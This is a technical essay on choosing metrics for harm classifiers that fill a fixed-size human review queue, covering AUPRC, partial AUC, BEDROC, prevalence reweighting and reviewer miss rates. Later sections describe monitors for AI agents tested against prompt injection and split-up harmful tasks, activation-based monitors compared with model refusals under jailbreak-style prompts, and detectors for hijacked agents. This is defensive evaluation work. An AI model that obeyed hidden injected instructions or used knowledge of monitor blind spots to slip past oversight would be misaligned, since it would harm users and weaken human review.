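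Prevalence is the same for every classifier on a given dataset, so the important difference is that precision–recall area divides the false-positive rate by the share of outputs flagged. A threshold that flags 0.1% of outputs has a weight of 1/0.001, or 1,000, and one that flags 10% has a weight of 10. The same false-positive rate therefore counts 100 times as much at the first threshold. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between the measures should depend on where in the ranking mistakes matter most, not on class imbalance.

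That goes slightly too far, because prevalence limits how unequal the weights can be. If half of all outputs are harmful, a threshold with 60% recall must flag at least 30% of outputs, so its weight cannot exceed 3.3. In the running example, classifier A reaches 60% recall after flagging about 0.1% of outputs, for a weight of about 940. AUPRC therefore emphasizes the top of the ranking much more strongly when harms are rare.

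### The gain from correcting one pair

The second theorem concerns the smallest possible ranking mistake, a benign output ranked directly above a harmful one. Swapping the two raises total AUC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, about one hundred-millionth in the running example. According to the theorem, the swap always raises AUPRC more when the pair is higher in the ranking.

The exact gain is easy to calculate. If the benign output is at place r and the harmful output below it is the i-th harmful one, the swap raises precision at that harmful output from i/(r + 1) to i/r. AUPRC therefore rises by

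i / [I × r × (r + 1)].

In A's ranking, correcting a pair at place 500 adds about 4,500 times as much as correcting one at place 50,000. The weights in the first theorem suggest a ratio of only 100. The proof of the second theorem holds the share flagged fixed, but the swap also reduces the number of outputs flagged at that threshold by one, so the gain depends on precision as well as place.

As a result, the theorem has exceptions. Consider the ranking N N N N P P P P N P, where P is a positive and N is a negative. Swapping the fourth and fifth items raises precision at the swapped positive from 1/5 to 1/4, a gain of 0.050. Swapping the ninth and tenth raises it from 1/2 to 5/9, a larger gain of 0.056. Exceptions like this require a dense run of positives between the two swapped pairs. When harms are very rare, such a run is unlikely and precision usually falls further down the list, so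 the emphasis on the top is even stronger than the theorem implies.

### Weight on the top and dependence on prevalence

AUPRC gives more weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking, and its value changes with the prevalence of harmful outputs. The dispute over AUPRC mixes these two properties, which simulations by Richardson and colleagues help to separate.

They drew scores for 10,000 cases from fixed distributions, with one positive for every 1, 9 or 99 negatives, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. The three classifiers differed only in how far the positives' scores lay above the negatives'. Each classifier's typical total AUC was the same at all three ratios, while its AUPRC fell sharply as positives became rarer. Subtracting the AUPRC of random scores, or dividing by it, did not remove the effect.

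A further simulation borrowed two classifiers from Saito and Rehmsmeier, one strong and one weak at the top of the ranking. Their score distributions are simple enough to work out the measures exactly. Total AUC is 0.80 for both. Partial AUC up to a false-positive rate of 0.1, divided by 0.1, is 0.45 for the strong one and 0.18 for the weak one, at any prevalence. AUPRC behaves differently:

| Prevalence | AUPRC, strong at the top | AUPRC, weak at the top |
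|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 1% | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| 0.01% | 0.06 | 0.0003 |

Total AUC fails to distinguish the two classifiers because it gives every part of the ranking equal weight, not because of class imbalance, since AUPRC distinguishes them even when half of the cases are positive. Partial AUC fixes the weighting without depending on prevalence. With the traffic and budget of the running example, reviewers would find about 18 harms a day with the strong classifier and one every two or three days with the weak one.

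Results on real data fit this account. Richardson and colleagues compared a simple baseline with a leading model for predicting which parts of an antibody bind to its target. The leading model was ahead by only 0.02 in total AUC, but by 0.09 in AUPRC and 0.07 in partial AUC up to a false-positive rate of 0.1. Balancing the classes by random sampling did not widen the gap in total AUC.

Prevalence can also change which classifier has the higher AUPRC. On a test set that is half harmful, B beats A by 0.90 to 0.86. At a prevalence of 10%, A leads by 0.68 to 0.54, and at 0.01% its AUPRC is 27 times B's. A developer who used AUPRC on a balanced test set would therefore pick the classifier that finds 5 harms a day over the one that finds 57. (One can avoid this by reweighting the test set to the prevalence expected in use.)

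AUPRC's emphasis on the highest-scored outputs is useful when choosing between two classifiers that will feed the same queue, and its dependence on prevalence isn't a problem as long as the test reflects live traffic. That dependence does make AUPRC harder to use for tracking one classifier over time. If the service had 50 harmful outputs a day instead of 100, A's AUPRC would drop from 0.034 to 0.018, although reviewers would still find just over half of the harms.

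Staffing forecasts need a measure that responds to prevalence. AUPRC does, but it is awkward for this purpose because it averages precision over every level of recall, including levels that the reviewers never reach. A's AUPRC is 3.4%, while 5.7% of the outputs in its queue are harmful, and only the second figure describes what reviewers will see.

Total AUC also has a weakness, because it is stable only if the added benign outputs resemble the existing ones. When Richardson and colleagues added many copies of the lowest-scored negative to the antibody data, total AUC rose and AUPRC did not change. If the service's traffic doubled because of a new spell-checking feature whose outputs all ranked below every harmful one, A's total AUC would rise from 0.80 to 0.90, while the queue and AUPRC would stay the same.

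### Common and rare categories of harm

McDermott and colleagues' third theorem is about fairness between groups. Suppose the cases fall into two subgroups, and the scores are calibrated for the subgroup with fewer positives. As prevalence in that subgroup approaches zero, the single correction that would most increase AUPRC almost certainly lies entirely within the other subgroup.

The same reasoning applies to categories of harm. Suppose half of the service's outputs are about health and include 95 of the 100 harmful ones, and the other half are about chemistry and include the other 5. If a score of 5% or more means at least a 5% chance of harm, then at most 100 chemistry outputs can have such a score, since 100 would account for all 5 harmful ones. In general, the share of a subgroup that scores above t cannot exceed its prevalence divided by t. Chemistry outputs therefore mostly rank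 lower, where corrections add little to AUPRC.

McDermott and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial data with a prevalence of 5% in one group and 1% in the other, and an initial total AUC of about 0.85. In one version, they made 50 corrections in a row, each time choosing the pair whose correction most improved the measure. In another, they shuffled the ranking slightly in 15 random ways, kept the best result, and repeated this 25 times. They ran both versions on 20 random datasets.

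When they optimized total AUC, ranking within both groups improved at a similar pace. When they optimized AUPRC, ranking improved much faster in the group with more positives, and in the shuffling version it got worse in the other group. Each group had only 200 cases in the first version and 100 in the second, so the group with fewer positives had about two in the first and one in the second. The effect is in the direction the theorem predicts, but its size could be quite different in a realistic dataset.

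The results on real data are mixed. McDermott and colleagues trained boosted decision trees on four public datasets about income, reoffending, law students and hospital patients, and compared groups by sex and by race. They tested whether models that scored high overall on AUPRC favored the higher-prevalence group more than models that scored high overall on total AUC. They found no consistent pattern when the groups had similar prevalence, but AUPRC favored the higher-prevalence group more strongly when prevalence differed more.

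The size of this effect had a rank correlation of 0.905 with the difference in prevalence, though across only eight comparisons from four datasets. McDermott and colleagues describe the effect as mild and suggest that this is because the groups' prevalences differed by much less than the factor of five in the artificial data. Categories of harm can differ in prevalence by a factor of five, as OpenAI's estimates do for messages with signs of psychosis or mania and messages with signs of suicidal thinking.

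The bias could affect which version of a classifier a developer keeps. Suppose one of the harmful chemistry outputs is at place 1,500 in A's ranking, and the developer can make only one of two changes:

| Change | Gain in AUPRC | Harmful–benign pairs corrected | Extra harms in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a health harm from place 400 to place 100 | 0.0008 | about 290 | 0 |
| Move the chemistry harm from place 1,500 to place 900 | 0.0003 | about 590 | 1 |

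AUPRC favors the first change, which only rearranges outputs that reviewers would read anyway. Total AUC, which counts corrected pairs, favors the second.

McDermott and colleagues recommend total AUC for dividing scarce resources among groups, even though they accept that the highest scores matter most in that situation. Total AUC is a weak remedy for a review queue because it averages over all harmful outputs. The 95 health harms still determine 95% of it, and it gives no extra weight to the highest scores. Recall at budget has a similar problem when it pools the categories, since A's 57 harms could all be about health. Reporting recall separately for each category is safer, and an operator who has to cover both can reserve part of the review budget for chemistry.

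### What changes when the review budget is fixed

McDermott and colleagues still recommend AUPRC when false positives are the more serious mistakes and fairness between groups is not a concern, such as when chemists pick a few molecules for costly laboratory tests. They prefer total AUC when nobody knows how a model will be used, or when missing a positive is much worse than a false alarm.

That last recommendation assumes that the operator will lower the threshold when a miss would do serious harm. The paper's example is early cancer screening, where doctors would flag many patients, so mistakes among the highest scores would not change who gets missed. A team that can read only 1,000 outputs a day cannot lower its threshold, however bad a missed harm would be. Ranking mistakes around place 1,000 affect whether reviewers see a harmful output, unlike mistakes around place 500,000. The argument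 against AUPRC therefore mostly fails for a review queue of fixed length, which is more like the choice of molecules.

AUPRC still gives too much weight to the top of the ranking and too little to the review cutoff. In A's ranking, correcting a pair at place 100 raises AUPRC about ten times as much as correcting a pair that straddles the cutoff at place 1,000, but only the second correction gives reviewers another harm. Moving A's 60 highest-scored harms into the first 60 places would double its partial AUC and raise its AUPRC from 0.034 to 0.60, but would barely help reviewers.

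AUPRC also has no cutoff, so it scores C above A. Precision at C's harmful outputs rises from 0.1% at the first to 9.1% at the last, and AUPRC counts all of them, even though reviewers stop just before reaching the first. Counting them makes sense only for a team whose review budget might grow.

Richardson and colleagues recommend partial AUC for cases like this. Their example is a laboratory that can test only 100 of 100,000 antibodies, the same proportion as in the running example, and they suggest limiting the false-positive rate to 0.1. But that limit allows about 10,000 false positives, a hundred times the number of antibodies the laboratory can test. C would score 0.99 and A 0.62 at that limit, although A would score higher than C if the limit matched the laboratory's capacity.

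## Is it enough to count the harms that land in the review queue?

*Recall at budget* is the share of harmful outputs that reach the review queue, and *precision at budget* is the share of the queue that is harmful. In the running example, a classifier that puts h harmful outputs in the queue has a recall of h / 100 and a precision of h / 1,000. Both metrics are proportional to h, so they rank two classifiers the same way if the classifiers score the same outputs and fill queues of the same length. The F1 score, a common average of precision and recall, equals 2h / 1,100 here, so it also gives the same ranking.

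Precision and recall can move in opposite directions when the outputs change. If a queue of 1,000 outputs contains 60 of the 100 harmful ones on Monday and 80 of 200 on Tuesday, precision rises from 6% to 8% while recall falls from 60% to 40%.

Chemists who screen large libraries of compounds by computer, like review teams, can check only the highest-ranked items. They often divide precision at budget by prevalence and call the result the *enrichment factor*. It is about 570 for classifier A and 50 for classifier B, out of a possible 1,000. On the scale that *Prodrug-ML* uses for drug candidates, anything from 40 up is "extremely high", so B would get the top grade despite finding 5 harms out of 100. The scale makes more sense for chemists who test the top 1% of a library, because their enrichment factor cannot exceed 100.

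### A fixed queue or a fixed false-positive rate

Many papers report recall at a fixed false-positive rate instead of a fixed review budget, which makes little difference when harms are rare. In the running example, a classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.1% flags between 1,000 and 1,100 outputs, at most 100 more than the budget of 1,000. The two recalls can differ only by the harms among those extra outputs. For A, recall is 60% at the fixed rate and 57% at the fixed budget.

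Classifier C is the exception, because it ranks 1,000 benign outputs first and all 100 harmful outputs directly after them. Its recall is 100% if the limit is 1,000 false positives, but zero if the limit is 1,000 reviewed outputs.

Recall at a fixed false-positive rate and recall within a fixed-size review queue are only weakly related when harms are common. If half of a million test outputs were harmful, a classifier with 60% recall at a 0.1% false-positive rate would flag about 300,000 outputs. A review queue of 1,000 could hold at most 0.2% of the harmful outputs.

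### Training for the top fraction

Boyd, Mohri and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy at the Top*, turned the cutoff itself into a training objective. They choose a fraction τ of all outputs, which would be 0.1% here, and set the threshold so that this fraction scores above it. For harmful and benign outputs, their loss is

½ × (share of benign outputs above the threshold + share of harmful outputs below it).

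If the queue contains h harms, the first share is (1,000 − h) / 999,900 and the second is (100 − h) / 100. Both fall as h rises, so the loss ranks classifiers in the same order as recall at budget. The loss is 0.22 for A and 0.48 for B.

Boyd and colleagues use a fraction because a fixed number of places in the ranking does not transfer to datasets of other sizes. But a review team can read only a fixed number of outputs a day. If that number is 1,000, the team reads 0.2% of the outputs when the service produces half a million and 0.05% when it produces two million. The operator can choose τ from typical traffic for training, but should test the classifier with the number of outputs that people will read.

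Training is awkward because the threshold changes whenever the scores change, but it always equals the score of some training example. Boyd and colleagues take each example in turn, assume that its score is the threshold, and solve a convex problem that penalizes benign examples that score above or just below it and harmful examples that score below or just above it. They keep the solution whose assumed threshold is closest to the actual threshold. Training on a day's traffic would require a million optimizations, although they can run in parallel.

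Their experiments also show that precision at a single cutoff can be noisy. On the ionosphere data that Rudin also used, their method had a precision of 0.89 ± 0.04 in the top 19% of the ranking and 0.85 ± 0.24 in the top 1%. For SVMperf, a rival method, the figures were 0.89 ± 0.06 and 0.35 ± 0.41. The top 1% of the whole dataset is only three or four radar returns, so one mistake changes precision by at least 0.25.

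### A gradual cutoff from drug screening

A fixed cutoff also ignores the order inside the queue and everything below it, as *Estimation of the applicability domain of kernel-based machine learning models* objects about the enrichment factor. Truchon and Bayly addressed this in *Evaluating Virtual Screening Methods* (2007) with a score called BEDROC (Boltzmann-enhanced discrimination of ROC). It gives each positive a credit that shrinks exponentially with its place in the ranking:

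credit = e^(−α × place / number of outputs)

Researchers average the credits and rescale the result so that the worst possible ranking scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The parameter α sets how fast the credit shrinks, and *Evaluating the performance of drug-repurposing technologies* describes 1/α as the fraction of the list where the weight matters. α must be 1,000 to match the running example. A harmful output in 100th place then gets a credit of 0.90, one in 1,000th place gets 0.37, and one in 5,000th place gets less than 0.01.

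This credit equals the chance that reviewers would reach the output if the daily budget followed an exponential distribution with an average of 1,000 reviews. Reviewers would then find an average of 37 harms a day with A and 95 with a perfect ranking. A's BEDROC is the ratio of the two, 0.39.

| Classifier | Recall at budget | Recall with 1,000 false positives | BEDROC, α = 1,000 | BEDROC, α = 20 |
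|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57% | 60% | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| B | 5% | 5% | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| C | 0% | 100% | 0.37 | 0.98 |
| D | 20% | 20% | 0.21 | 0.95 |

With α at 1,000, BEDROC ranks A first and C a close second, even though C has no harms in its review queue. C's score is misleading if the review budget is fixed.

A poor choice of α does more damage. *Prodrug-ML* uses values of 20, 50 and 80, which put most of the weight on the top 5%, 2% and 1.25% of the list. In the running example, the top 5% is 50,000 outputs, and setting α to 20 moves the best classifier for these reviewers to third place.

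Total AUC and BEDROC can rank two classifiers differently. C's total AUC is 0.999 and A's is 0.80, yet A scores higher on BEDROC with a suitable α. According to *Structure-Based Virtual Screening*, Nicholls argued that the ROC curve is sufficient because BEDROC and total AUC correlate in screening simulations. But a correlation over many simulations does not help an operator choose between two particular classifiers.

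### Tied scores can leave no usable threshold

Both recall at budget and recall at a fixed false-positive rate require scores that separate outputs finely enough to place a cutoff. If a share φ of benign cases ties for the top score, every threshold that flags anything has a false-positive rate of at least φ, so an operator who needs a lower rate has no usable threshold.

Pramod and colleagues tested monitors for AI agents with a 10% limit on the false-positive rate. One monitor, which rated the intent of the whole conversation, caught 96% of attacks in which a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking steps. On prompt injection, where the attacker hides an instruction in material that the agent reads, the lowest false-positive rate it could reach was 63%. Another monitor's lowest rate was 86%. Averaging five ratings for each message did not solve the problem.

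The likely reason is that the benign cases in the injection test also contained the attacker's instruction, which the agent had declined to follow. A monitor that judges the content of the conversation is therefore given alarming text in both the attacks and the benign cases. When Pramod and colleagues had the monitor rate the agent's current action instead, with the same conversation as context, it caught 99.7% of the injection attacks within the 10% limit.

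Much smaller ties matter too. If 0.2% of benign outputs in the running example tied for first place with all 100 harmful ones, total AUC would be 0.999, but only about 48 of the harmful outputs would land in the queue.

A finer score often reduces ties. Some safety classifiers return only "safe" or "unsafe", and for these Pramod and colleagues use the probability of "unsafe" as the score, which can take many more values. Where ties remain, developers should report the average recall over random orderings of the tied outputs, since a convenient ordering could put every harmful one first.

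### Harms that the model has already refused

A monitor can catch many harmful requests and still add little to existing safeguards. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) compared monitors with the simplest safeguard, the model's own refusals. They studied 15 open models and 38 monitors that use a model's internal activations, on 1,712 harmful and 536 benign prompts. The prompts were reworded versions of existing requests, many wrapped in persuasive arguments or jailbreak-style text.

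A refusal is a yes-or-no decision, so each model has just one false-alarm rate. The typical model refused 4.5% of the benign prompts and 32% of the harmful ones. Mishra and colleagues set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many benign prompts as the model refused.

A monitor called Latent Guard caught 23% of harmful prompts when it used activations from the end of the user's instruction, and 44% when it used activations from just before the reply. (The gain over refusals was smaller when measured within each model, with a median of 7 percentage points.) Llama Guard 3, a separately trained safety classifier that uses only the text, caught 39.5%.

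The 44% figure looks less useful when split by whether the model refused or answered. At the median, this monitor flagged 94% of the harmful prompts that the model refused and 18% of those it answered. These rates imply that the model had already refused about seven in ten of the harmful prompts the monitor flagged. A refusal is a benign output, so a team looking for harmful outputs would gain nothing from reading those.

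Even the remaining catches may contain few harmful outputs. Mishra and colleagues identified refusals by searching replies for stock phrases, which misses refusals worded differently. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts that this method had labeled as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. The audit covered answered prompts in general, so it does not give the share of harmful replies among the flagged ones.

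Every monitor that clearly outperformed the model's refusals also tracked the model's decision to refuse. Such a monitor is likely to fail when a clever prompt keeps the model from refusing, which is when an operator most needs a second check.

One weakness of the comparison is that its threshold rests on about 24 flagged benign prompts per model. The result also depends on which benign prompts set the threshold. One simple monitor beat the refusals by 47 percentage points when those prompts were harmless requests containing alarming words, but fell 8 points behind when they were harmless requests placed inside jailbreak-style prompts.

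### The most probable harm may not be the most useful to review

Recall at budget counts every harmful output equally, but reviewers can prevent much more damage by finding some than by finding others. Facebook (2019), in *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook*, argues that content does harm by being seen, and that views are very uneven: one post can spread within hours while another sits online for years without a reader. Severity matters as well, and so does the chance that a reviewer can still do something. Multiplying these factors gives a rough value for each review:

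value = chance of harm × damage per viewer × viewers × chance that a review prevents the damage

Suppose a reviewer has time for two of the following outputs, with damage in arbitrary units:

| Output | Chance of harm | Damage per viewer | Viewers | Chance that a review prevents the damage | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult in a private chat, already read | 60% | 1 | 1 | 10% | 0.06 |
| Scam email, already sent | 40% | 10 | 5 | 20% | 4 |
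| Slur in a draft of a public post | 30% | 2 | 50 | 90% | 27 |
| Wrong drug dose in an unpublished leaflet | 5% | 20 | 50 | 90% | 45 |

Sorting by the chance of harm puts the insult and the scam email in the queue, where the reviewer finds one harmful output on average and prevents about 4 units of damage. If the outputs are sorted by value instead, the reviewer sees the post and the leaflet and finds only 0.35 harmful outputs on average, but prevents 72 units of damage. Recall at budget would be higher for the first queue.

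Review time matters too. If the leaflet takes twice as long to check as the others, its value per unit of time is 22.5, so it ranks below the post.

*Risk Is Not Review Value* tests a similar formula, without a separate term for viewers, on wrong answers from language models. The benchmark's creators took 120 facts from financial reports and scientific papers, wrote 360 wrong answers by introducing known kinds of error, and matched them with 360 correct ones. They then compared a queue sorted by the estimated chance of error with one that was also based on severity and how easily the evidence allows a correction.

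Each queue had room for 144 reviews. The first contained about 142 wrong answers and the second about 144, so their recall was nearly the same. But under the benchmark's rules for what a reviewer can correct, the first queue led to about 43 corrections and the second to about 102.

Much of this gain comes from how the researchers built the test. They set the weights for each kind of error by hand, giving a wrong number a correctability of 1.00 and an overstated scope a correctability of 0.09. Their rules for counting corrections also depend on the kind of error. Raising the components of the weights by 0.2 erased the gain. The test used no human reviewers, and half of the answers were wrong, far more than in the running example.

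With the second queue, the severity-weighted share of wrong answers left unreviewed also rose, from 0.55 to 0.67, because some of the most severe errors were the hardest to correct. An operator who uses such a formula therefore has to decide whether an output that nobody can correct is still worth reviewing, for example because a reviewer could block it or warn someone.

A flag's timing affects whether a reviewer can act on it. Pramod and colleagues also score monitors by counting only flags raised after an agent's first harmful commitment and before it completes the harmful task. With false alarms limited to 10%, the best monitor by this standard flagged 93% of the split-up attacks, but only 50% within that window. Nearly all the mistimed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm, so a reviewer might reasonably dismiss them.

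### Reviewers overlook rare harms

A harmful output in the queue prevents nothing if the reviewer takes it for a benign one:

harms found = harms in the queue × reviewer recall

If reviewers recognize 70% of the harmful outputs they read, the team finds about 40 harms a day with A instead of 57.

Psychologists have good evidence that people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the classic experiment by Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in which participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Later experiments found the same effect in searches for letters, driving hazards, weapons in luggage and signs of cancer in mammograms. Radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible despite their training, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe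 trials*.

The prevalence of harms that reviewers face is the queue's precision, which is far higher than the 0.01% in the traffic. It is 5.7% with A and 0.5% with B, and the figure for B is close to the 0.3–0.4% that *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives for breast-cancer screening. A better classifier may therefore both put more harms in the queue and make reviewers less likely to overlook them.

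Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) explain in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that when targets are rare, people mostly remain just as able to tell them from other items, but demand more evidence before reporting one. Feedback seems to matter a great deal, because people who learn after each decision whether they were right see a long run of correct "no" answers and become more reluctant to say "yes". Without feedback, the effect shrinks or disappears in several tasks. In some classification tasks it reverses, and people start to count milder cases as members of a category that has become rare.

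That makes it hard to predict what happens in content moderation. The 62 comparisons that Caruso and colleagues collected used medical images, simulated luggage, objects, shapes or letters, and their low-prevalence conditions ranged from 1% to 30%. Reading text for harm involves more judgment than spotting a shape, and moderators seldom learn what they missed. They might overlook subtle harms or start flagging harmless outputs.

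Attempts to help people find more rare targets have a poor record. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven experiments by Wolfe and colleagues in which only one change helped. Short periods when targets were common and people got feedback led them to find more of the rare targets, but also raised false alarms.

Another option is to have a second person read each output, which uses two reviews per output. Suppose each reader catches 70% of the harms and their mistakes are independent, so that two readers together catch 91%. With A, whose harms are spread evenly through the queue, reading the top 500 outputs twice would find about 26 harms, fewer than the 40 found by reading 1,000 once. If the same harms filled the first 60 places, reading 500 outputs twice would find about 55, compared with 42 from reading 1,000 once. The order of the queue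 can therefore matter even when reviewers always finish it. The gain from a second reader would be smaller if both readers tend to miss the same outputs.

Teams can estimate reviewer recall by planting outputs known to be harmful. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted outputs, their recall is roughly 70%. The planted cases should be about as difficult as real ones, and there should be few of them, because each takes up a review and makes harm look more common than it is. They are more useful for measuring recall than for improving it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting such cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

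## Does a test set with many harmful examples predict performance in use?

A random sample of 10,000 outputs from the running example would contain about one harmful output. Developers therefore add harmful examples that they have collected or written to their test sets. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked AI agents, which follow an attacker's hidden instructions. They calculated that attacks or other anomalies made up between 16.5% and 86.3% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. Hermary and colleagues list one image benchmark that is 90% anomalies, so random scores get an AUPRC of about 0.90.

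Precision and F1 from a test set with many harmful examples do not apply directly to live traffic, but one can recompute them for the share of harmful outputs in that traffic. Recall and the false-positive rate stay the same only if the test examples resemble live traffic. A threshold chosen on the test set can perform poorly in use even if the classifier still ranks harmful outputs above most harmless ones.

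### Recomputing precision for another prevalence

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign outputs, and a classifier flags 900 of the harmful ones and 10 of the benign ones. Its precision is 98.9% and its F1 score is 0.94. The running example has 9,999 benign outputs for each harmful one, so estimating precision at that ratio requires counting each of the 10 false positives 9,999 times. Precision is then 900 / (900 + 99,990), or 0.9%. Bayes' rule gives the same result for a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

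Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, write the correction as

precision at π₀ = TP / (TP + w × FP), with w = π / (1 − π) × (1 − π₀) / π₀

where π is the prevalence in the test set, π₀ is the prevalence of interest, and TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives. The correction also works on a published precision without the raw counts, because the odds that a flag is correct change in proportion to the odds of harm. In the example, odds of 90 to 1 in the test become 90 to 9,999 in use. If a test produced no false positives, however, the formula gives a precision of 100% at every prevalence, which is rarely believable.

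Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, derives the matching formula for F1, with r as the number of harmful outputs per benign one:

F1 = 2 × TPR / (1 + TPR + FPR / r)

Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, plot precision against prevalence for a classifier with a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Classifier A has the same two rates at the point where it has flagged 1,000 benign outputs. The table compares these rates with the 90% and 1% from the example above:

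| Prevalence | Precision (60% recall, 0.1% FPR) | Precision (90% recall, 1% FPR) | F1 (60% recall, 0.1% FPR) | F1 (90% recall, 1% FPR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.8% | 98.9% | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 98.5% | 90.9% | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 85.8% | 47.6% | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 0.1% | 37.5% | 8.3% | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| 0.01% | 5.7% | 0.9% | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The classifier with 90% recall has the higher F1 when prevalence is 10% or more, but the lower F1 when prevalence is 1% or less. Brabec and colleagues show a similar reversal and warn that researchers could pick a prevalence that favors their own method. They recommend plotting F1 against prevalence instead of reporting a single value.

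Small errors in the false-positive rate change the corrected precision a lot. At a prevalence of 0.01%, precision is 5.7% if the false-positive rate is 0.1%, but 10.7% if the true rate is 0.05% and 3.8% if it is 0.15%. A test with 1,000 benign outputs is too small to distinguish these rates, because it would produce about one false positive at any of them.

### Average precision at a chosen prevalence

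AUPRC depends on prevalence too. Siblini and colleagues recompute it by using the corrected precision at every threshold, from the strictest to the loosest:

reweighted AUPRC = Σₖ (TPRₖ − TPRₖ₋₁) × (precision at π₀)ₖ

Classifier B has the higher AUPRC on a balanced test set, but reweighting the same results to a prevalence of 0.01% gives A a much higher AUPRC than B. The reweighted ranking is the right one for a team that can do 1,000 reviews. Reweighting works where the simpler adjustments that Richardson and colleagues tried did not, because it corrects each point on the curve separately.

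Some developers instead discard test examples at random until the class ratio matches live traffic. Siblini and colleagues did this 1,000 times on credit-card data in which 0.17% of transactions were fraudulent, and the average result was very close to the one from their formula. A single random draw is less reliable, and discarding harmful examples wastes the scarcest data. When Abbasi and colleagues discarded attacks to reach a prevalence of 2% in an earlier version of their study, the confidence interval for one detector's AUPRC was 2.46 times as wide as with reweighting.

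The choice of π₀, the prevalence to which AUPRC is reweighted, can change which classifier scores highest. On four datasets with a prevalence below 1%, Siblini and colleagues found that AUPRC reweighted to 50% gave model rankings closer to those from total AUC than to those from ordinary AUPRC. This reweighting makes results from different datasets comparable, but it removes most of AUPRC's emphasis on the top of the ranking. They advise setting π₀ to a realistic prevalence and, for a system about to go into use, to the lowest prevalence the operator expects.

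### What carries over if only the class ratio changes

These corrections assume that recall and the false-positive rate at each threshold are the same in the test and in use. That requires the scores within each class to have the same distribution in both. If they do, the ROC curve, total AUC and partial AUC are also the same.

Recall at budget also depends on prevalence, but an enriched test set can still predict it. Suppose the test set has 1,000 harmful and 100,000 benign outputs. Each harmful output then represents 0.1 harmful outputs in a day's traffic, and each benign output represents about 10 benign ones. The predicted review queue includes test outputs from the top of the ranking down until these weights add up to the budget of 1,000. For A, the weights reach the budget after about 566 harmful and 94 benign test outputs, which predicts 57 harmful outputs in the queue.

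Williams checked the conversion on artificial data. He tested a classifier on 5,000 positives and 5,000 negatives, then predicted its precision–recall curve for 500 positives and 5,000 negatives. The prediction agreed well with the measured curve. The data were designed to meet the assumption, so the check supports the algebra but doesn't show how often real traffic meets it.

The same assumption explains what happens when developers rebalance the *training* data. For an ideal classifier,

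log-odds of harm = log(likelihood ratio) + log(harmful / benign in the training data).

The likelihood ratio does not depend on how common harm is, so training on equal numbers of harmful and benign outputs instead of live traffic adds log(9,999), or about 9.2, to every output's log-odds. The ranking stays the same, but the probabilities become far too high. An output in A's top group has a 5.7% chance of being harmful, but an ideal classifier trained on balanced data would put it at 99.8%. A 50% threshold on that classifier would flag outputs with as little as a 0.01% chance of being harmful. Subtracting 9.2 from the log-odds fixes the probabilities. A fixed-length queue doesn't need this correction because it uses only the ranking.

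Real classifiers only approximate these log-odds, so rebalancing can change their rankings, and the effect depends on the method. A developer who keeps one day's 100 harmful outputs and a random 100 of the benign ones has only about a 10% chance of including any of the 1,000 highest-scored benign outputs. The model would then learn little about the outputs that fill the queue. Giving harmful examples more weight avoids this because every benign output stays in the training data.

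### When the benign outputs are of a different kind

Datasets with different shares of harmful outputs often differ in the kinds of outputs they contain. *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems* (2026) points out that when the share of correct translations changes between datasets, the correct translations may also differ in character, and the ROC curve of a program that looks for translation errors may change.

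In medicine this is known as the *spectrum effect*. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives the example of a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. One study compares infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from an orthopedic clinic, and finds a recall of 97% and a false-positive rate of 3%. At a prevalence of 10%, Bayes' rule then gives a precision of 78%. A second study tests the general population, where more people are borderline cases. Recall is 72%, the false-positive rate is 8%, and precision at the same prevalence is 50%. Correcting for prevalence cannot remove this difference, because recall and the false-positive rate differ between the two studies.

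For AI outputs, the share of hard negatives is especially important. The overall false-positive rate is an average over the kinds of benign output:

FPR = Σ (share of benign outputs of this kind × FPR for this kind)

Abbasi and colleagues measured this effect for a detector that uses an agent's choice of tools and a few features of its behavior. They tested it on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic agent sessions, and set its threshold to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data. On the test data, it flagged 77% of attacks and 19% of benign sessions. About half of the test sessions were attacks, so its precision was around 80%. At an attack rate of 2%, precision falls to 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every real one. Its reweighted AUPRC is 0.52 at an attack rate of 10%, 0.23 at 2% and 0.16 at 1%.

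Changing only the mix of benign sessions moves the precision by a factor of three:

| Benign sessions | False-positive rate | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sessions only | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| 73% ordinary, 27% hard negatives (the test set) | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Hard negatives only | 38.7% | 3.9% |

Abbasi and colleagues recommend reporting the false-positive rate for each kind of benign session. An operator can then weight these rates by the mix of benign sessions in their own traffic. For example, if hard negatives made up 5% of benign sessions, the overall false-positive rate would be 13.1%, and precision at a 2% attack rate would be 10.7%. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how closely the operator's hard negatives resemble those in the test.

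### A commercial service at three assumed prevalences

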